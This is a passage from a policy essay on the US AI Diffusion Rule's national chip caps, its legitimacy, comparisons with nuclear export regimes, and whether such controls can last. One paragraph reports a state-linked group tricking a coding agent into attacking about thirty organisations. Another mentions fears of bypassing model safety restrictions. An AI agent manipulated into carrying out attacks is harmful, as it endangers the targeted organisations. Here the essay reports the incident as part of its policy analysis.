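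The claim that 50,000 H100-equivalents was ample is therefore right for Poland and probably for most of the world. The 150 or so capped countries could together have licensed about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, half of the roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared. But a country could not transfer its unused share, and investors wanted to build in a few places with cheap power or rich sponsors, where the cap was far too small for the projects that followed.

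### Other limits on building

Companies and governments would have adapted to the caps if BIS had enforced them. Nscale might have applied for national authorisation, and Portugal might have won a doubled allocation, enough for two buildings like the first one at Sines. But lenders might have refused to finance some of these sites while approval was uncertain, so even projects the rule would have allowed might not have gone ahead.

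Electricity also limits how many chips a country can use, with or without caps. Malaysia restricted approvals for non-AI data centres because of their demand for power and water but continued to prioritise AI projects, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Developers in Johor alone have 8,542 MW in their pipeline, about 18 times the capacity of the Nusajaya campus, and may not get enough power for all of it.

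Nscale had trouble getting a grid connection in the United Kingdom, a Tier 1 country. Andrade (2026) reports in *Microsoft deixa projeto de datacenter com Nscale no Reino Unido* that Microsoft withdrew from one of the company's main British data centre projects in October 2026, after delays pushed the expected power supply beyond 2030. A source familiar with the Portuguese project told Andrade that the plans for Sines had not changed.

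## Is it legitimate to ration a general-purpose technology by country?

Poland's government thought its cap was unfair, even though the country would probably have stayed below it. Whether it was legitimate for the United States to set a cap at all is a separate question from whether the cap was too low. It is a hard question because AI chips are a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every part of an economy, as electricity is. Governments have long restricted exports of missile parts and uranium, but limiting how much computing power a friendly country could own was new.

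### The case for rationing

The defence of the AI Diffusion Rule rests on four premises:

1. A state may decide which of its goods and technologies foreigners can buy.
2. The most dangerous uses of AI depend on the most powerful models, and developers need large clusters of chips to train them.
3. A limit on large clusters leaves most ordinary uses alone, because people can still buy small quantities, rent computing power and use models over the internet.
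4. Companies that prove they are secure can earn higher limits.

If all this is right, the United States may limit the number of chips that go to each country.

States have wide freedom to refuse exports. World trade law generally forbids export quotas, but it makes exceptions for certain measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and BIS justified the rule on national security grounds. But the rule also covered chips made in Taiwan and sold in Poland, and models trained in Paris. A country's right to withhold its own goods does not obviously let it control sales between two other countries. The US government responds that those goods depend on American tools and designs, which come with conditions.

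The argument depends mainly on the link between large clusters and danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It argues that computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the force of a nuclear weapon. Chips are also physical, so officials can control them more easily than data or algorithms.

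People can misuse a powerful model without owning the cluster that trained it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers used a commercial service, which is the kind of access the AI Diffusion Rule left open.

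That open access was an important part of the defence, but BIS did not promise it would last. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials seem to have feared that a way around the models' safety restrictions would give unapproved users powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

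Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exceptions for allies. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. The episode weakens the reassurance that a country short of chips can always use American models instead, because the government that limits the chips can also cut off the models. It is not evidence of bad faith in 2025, since a different administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule.

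Companies in capped countries could earn more chips. In BIS's announcement of the rule, a senior official, Matthew Borman, promised "paths that enable trusted partners" to benefit from AI. Those paths did not extend to frontier AI. A Polish company with perfect security could get many more chips, but not on the same terms as a German company.

### The case against

The critics' argument also has four premises:

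1. The same chips serve hospitals, banks and universities as well as weapons programmes.
2. A government that limits other countries' access to something so widely useful owes them a say in the limits, or at least reasons they could accept.
3. The United States gave the capped countries neither.
4. It intended the limits to keep these countries behind the frontier, however well they behaved.

On this view the rule was illegitimate even if American law allowed it.

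The case against the caps is weakest for hospitals and universities, because nearly all of them could have bought what they needed under the low-volume exemption. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper critical of controls based on computing power, argues more broadly that the Global South experiences such "security-through-scarcity" as "enforced technological underdevelopment". According to the paper, the limits hold back local developers, who then have to rent software and infrastructure from companies in richer countries. It also argues that a preoccupation with frontier models distracts from harms people in these countries already suffer, such as automated over-policing by imported systems.

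An allowance of 1,700 H100-equivalents a year would not have constrained most start-ups in Nairobi or Jakarta. The objection about dependence on American companies is stronger, because the rule gave large American cloud companies a much easier route to building big data centres in a capped country than it gave local firms.

The underlying disagreement is over whether Washington owed anyone an explanation. A shop's refusal to sell someone a car starts to work like a rule when no other shop sells cars. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the idea of a "chokepoint" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states at the centre of a network can coerce others by cutting them off. In 2025 no other supplier could have replaced American chips on a large scale. This did not oblige the United States to sell, but a friendly government could reasonably ask why it got less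 than its neighbour.

The 150 or so capped countries had little part in the decision. BIS spent a year consulting experts across the US government, but it asked for public comments only after issuing the rule, and received 67.

The text states the aim of keeping these countries behind. BIS wrote that the allocation would let them develop "any AI models short of the frontier". In his CSIS analysis, Barath Harithas accepts that few of them were ever serious contenders in leading AI research, but he sees a great difference between "you were never going to win anyway" and "you are not allowed to try". He writes that nobody tells American children they cannot be president, though almost none of them will be. A dominant power that formally puts its benefits out of reach should expect resentment instead of cooperation.

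Taken literally, Harithas's phrase slightly overstates the rule, which did not expressly ban frontier training on chips bought under an ordinary licence. His objection still holds, because it concerns what Washington told other countries about their place in AI development. A Polish company has no complaint against the United States if it fails to build a leading model for lack of money, but it does have one if BIS has decided in advance that it must stay a generation behind.

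How serious that complaint is depends on which of BIS's two purposes the limit serves. BIS wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and hostile states, a goal Poland shares. It also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, which the Export Control Reform Act treats as a matter of national security. Poland has much less reason to accept a limit for the second purpose, since its own companies would be among those left behind. A commentator in The Diplomat saw the rule mainly this way, as the start of a two-tier world order, and argued that keeping everyone else one step behind does nothing about the misuse of existing models.

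### Five tests of the procedure

People who disagree about the limits can still judge whether Washington set them fairly. Under a fair procedure, it would have published its criteria and its reasons for individual decisions, given countries a way to improve their position, accepted some duty in return, and let someone else review the result.

BIS published its caps and security conditions in detail, but its criteria for sorting countries were vague, and it gave no reasons for individual countries' placements. BIS itself noted that the Export Control Reform Act requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The caps and conditions came close to that standard, but the sorting did not.

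A government could get its cap doubled, but BIS described no route into Tier 1. The Carnegie Endowment thought a clearer path would reduce the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. In the CSIS analysis, Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries with large AI investments at risk. They would get higher caps and faster authorisation for their companies if they agreed to enforce export controls better. This would have given Malaysia more to work towards than the actual rule did.

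The United States took on almost no duty in return. The presumption of approval below the cap came closest to one, but BIS could change it with a new regulation. Even if a government gave all the assurances Washington wanted, the rule provided only that its allocation "may be increased".

Nobody outside the US government had a role in the annual review of the limits. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such regulations from the usual advance public comment requirements and from the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions in court. A capped government could complain through its embassy, as Poland's did.

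### How the supplier groups do it

Other controls on dangerous technology show whether these tests are realistic. The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their exports of nuclear goods. It began with talks among seven countries in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. The group describes its rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

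Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree by consensus on public guidelines and lists of goods, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Their main condition is that a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities before it can receive goods made specially for nuclear use. Members that import such goods must give the same assurances as non-members. For goods that also have other uses, an older version of the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* lists whether the buyer's country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the factors officials should consider.

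The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no "mechanism for limiting supply". It reports that its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside the inspection system. A country that meets the conditions can buy any number of reactors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also gives buyers something in return. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to help one another use it, and the nuclear-armed parties promise to pursue disarmament. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from a British treaty-verification organisation, presents the supplier guidelines as a way of meeting "obligations to facilitate peaceful nuclear cooperation".

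The group meets in private, though, and outsiders have complained that it imposes requirements they had no part in making, much as Europeans complained about the AI Diffusion Rule. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* criticises it for burying its answers to such complaints in a long, clumsily written document. A country can declare that it will follow the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that members also tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned down by one supplier will not simply get the goods from another. A buyer refused by mistake has no common body to appeal to.

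India's dealings with the Nuclear Suppliers Group show that a country can gain access to a restricted technology by meeting known conditions. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the group's members agreed to allow civilian nuclear exports to it. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accepted inspections of the civilian ones and kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests. India is still not a member of the group, because admission requires consensus.

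The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, including some electronics. It succeeded CoCom, which, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, coordinated Western limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members agree by consensus on public lists of controlled items, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. They have declared that they do not aim the arrangement at any state or group of states, but no treaty obliges them to supply anyone.

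| Test | AI Diffusion Rule | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Exact limits; vague criteria for the tiers | Yes, for supply and for membership | Public lists and membership criteria |
| Reasons for individual decisions | None for any country's tier | Members share refusals privately | Members share some refusals privately |
| A way to move up | More chips, but no route to Tier 1 | Accept inspections; apply to join | Apply to join |
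| A duty in return | None that was binding | Treaty duty to help peaceful use | None to supply |
| Review by someone else | Only other US departments | IAEA inspects buyers; nobody reviews refusals | None |

BIS compares worst with these groups on its criteria for countries and on what it offered in return. Its lack of outside review is harder to single out for criticism, since neither group lets a refused buyer appeal. But both groups mostly judge particular sales, so they have less to justify than a government that sets a total for a whole country.

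Both groups decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member of each, can block new controls. Washington therefore had good reason not to wait for Wassenaar to agree on AI chips. But Russia's veto hardly explains why Washington did not consult Poland.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear suppliers can be generous with reactors and strict with enrichment plants, because only the enrichment plants make the uranium for a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) asks its members to "exercise a policy of restraint" with sensitive facilities and technology, which can affect even a country in good standing. This is the closest nuclear parallel to keeping frontier clusters out of Tier 2, and it supports a special limit on such clusters more than a cap on all the chips in a country. A defender of national caps can fairly reply that chips have no equivalent of the harmless reactor, since ordinary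 data centre chips can become a training cluster if someone connects enough of them.

Uranium is also easier to inspect, because IAEA inspectors can weigh it and seal its containers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip and for what, detect diversion through third countries and prevent buyers from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls provide none of these abilities. A Polish promise of peaceful use would therefore have been harder to verify for chips than for uranium. BIS could at least count the chips it licensed, which may be why it relied so heavily on quantity limits.

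The chip industry also has far fewer suppliers than the nuclear industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The United States could therefore ration chips with little help, which no nuclear supplier could do with reactors. Having so few suppliers would also make an agreement easier, because only a few governments would need to participate actively.

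No treaty on AI resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but several writers have proposed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments approve chip sales to member countries by default and forbid sales to others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests a similar bargain that would mostly exempt small-scale computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the AI Diffusion Rule already made access conditional, and that a framework based on safety conditions would put conditional access on "firmer institutional ground".

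Under such an agreement, Poland would know what it had to promise, and the United States would owe it chips in return. Poland's consent would not be entirely free, since a country that stayed out could buy no chips. But Poland would have more say in the terms than it had in January 2025.

### Can such denial last?

Countries may find a way around even a fair rule, and unfairness gives them more reason to try. Harithas expected capped countries to seek Tier 1 status first, but he warned in the CSIS analysis that some might later take a "Third Way". They would develop their own modest chips and software, good enough for everyday AI and outside American control, perhaps using RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors. He compared this with China's push for self-sufficiency after the United States restricted Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company, in 2019.

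In his view, the AI Diffusion Rule would hold only as long as three things remained true:

- complying with it cost less than switching to other technology
- the alternatives were too inefficient to serve even as a mid-range substitute
- China's own AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

Huawei's chip shortage protected the first two in 2025, and it had eased only partly by late 2026. Chinese models, however, had improved. In July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, British and American government testers tried the model on a simulated attack against a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The White House believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, the model depended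 at least as much on gaps in the controls as on Chinese hardware.

The Third Way would be slower than Harithas's warning suggests. An Indian or Brazilian company could design an advanced chip, but the foreign direct product rule would almost certainly bring the chip under US export law. Only chips too weak to meet the regulatory threshold would escape the main controls.

Two earlier US attempts to restrict general-purpose technologies failed, the first quickly and the second slowly. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government dropped most of the controls by 2000. The government also deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the risk of losing access was enough to make even allies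 build their own systems, including Europe's Galileo.

Published model weights resemble encryption because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, while chips are more like satellites. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, offered its first services only in 2016, so a supplier of expensive hardware can keep its power for many years after its customers start looking for an alternative. Europe has started looking, and in the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) calls European scepticism about depending on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile".

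Falling costs can weaken controls even if nobody builds a rival industry. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report published in August (Sytsma, 2026), models this by having each actor compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that the capability is possible, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so more actors find it worth acquiring. The government then has to keep it from a growing number of actors, and may eventually be unable to sustain the effort.

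Export controls raise the cost, which delays the actors who could only just afford it. A simple example, with invented figures, shows how much time this might buy. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost halves every year. A group with $125 million can afford it after three years. If controls double the cost, the group has to wait four years, and if they quadruple it, five. In general, if controls multiply the cost by *k* and the cost halves every *T* years:

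delay = *T* × log₂ *k*

In this example, each extra year of delay requires the government to double the cost again. Sytsma therefore treats export controls as a way to buy time, and recommends enforcement methods that do not become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. Governments should use the time to build defences and to control whatever else a person needs to cause harm with an AI model's help, which for a biological weapon might include laboratory materials.

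This supports BIS's argument for spreading AI in stages better than it supports national caps. The model is about actors a government does not trust, and most buyers in Portugal or Poland were not among them. Checking those buyers would have taken up time that officials could have spent looking for smugglers. If a policy is meant to gain time, its makers also need some idea of when it should end. BIS set no allocation beyond 2027, but its licensing policy would have continued until BIS changed it. The rule also did not commit the United States to develop safeguards in the meantime or to share them with the capped countries.
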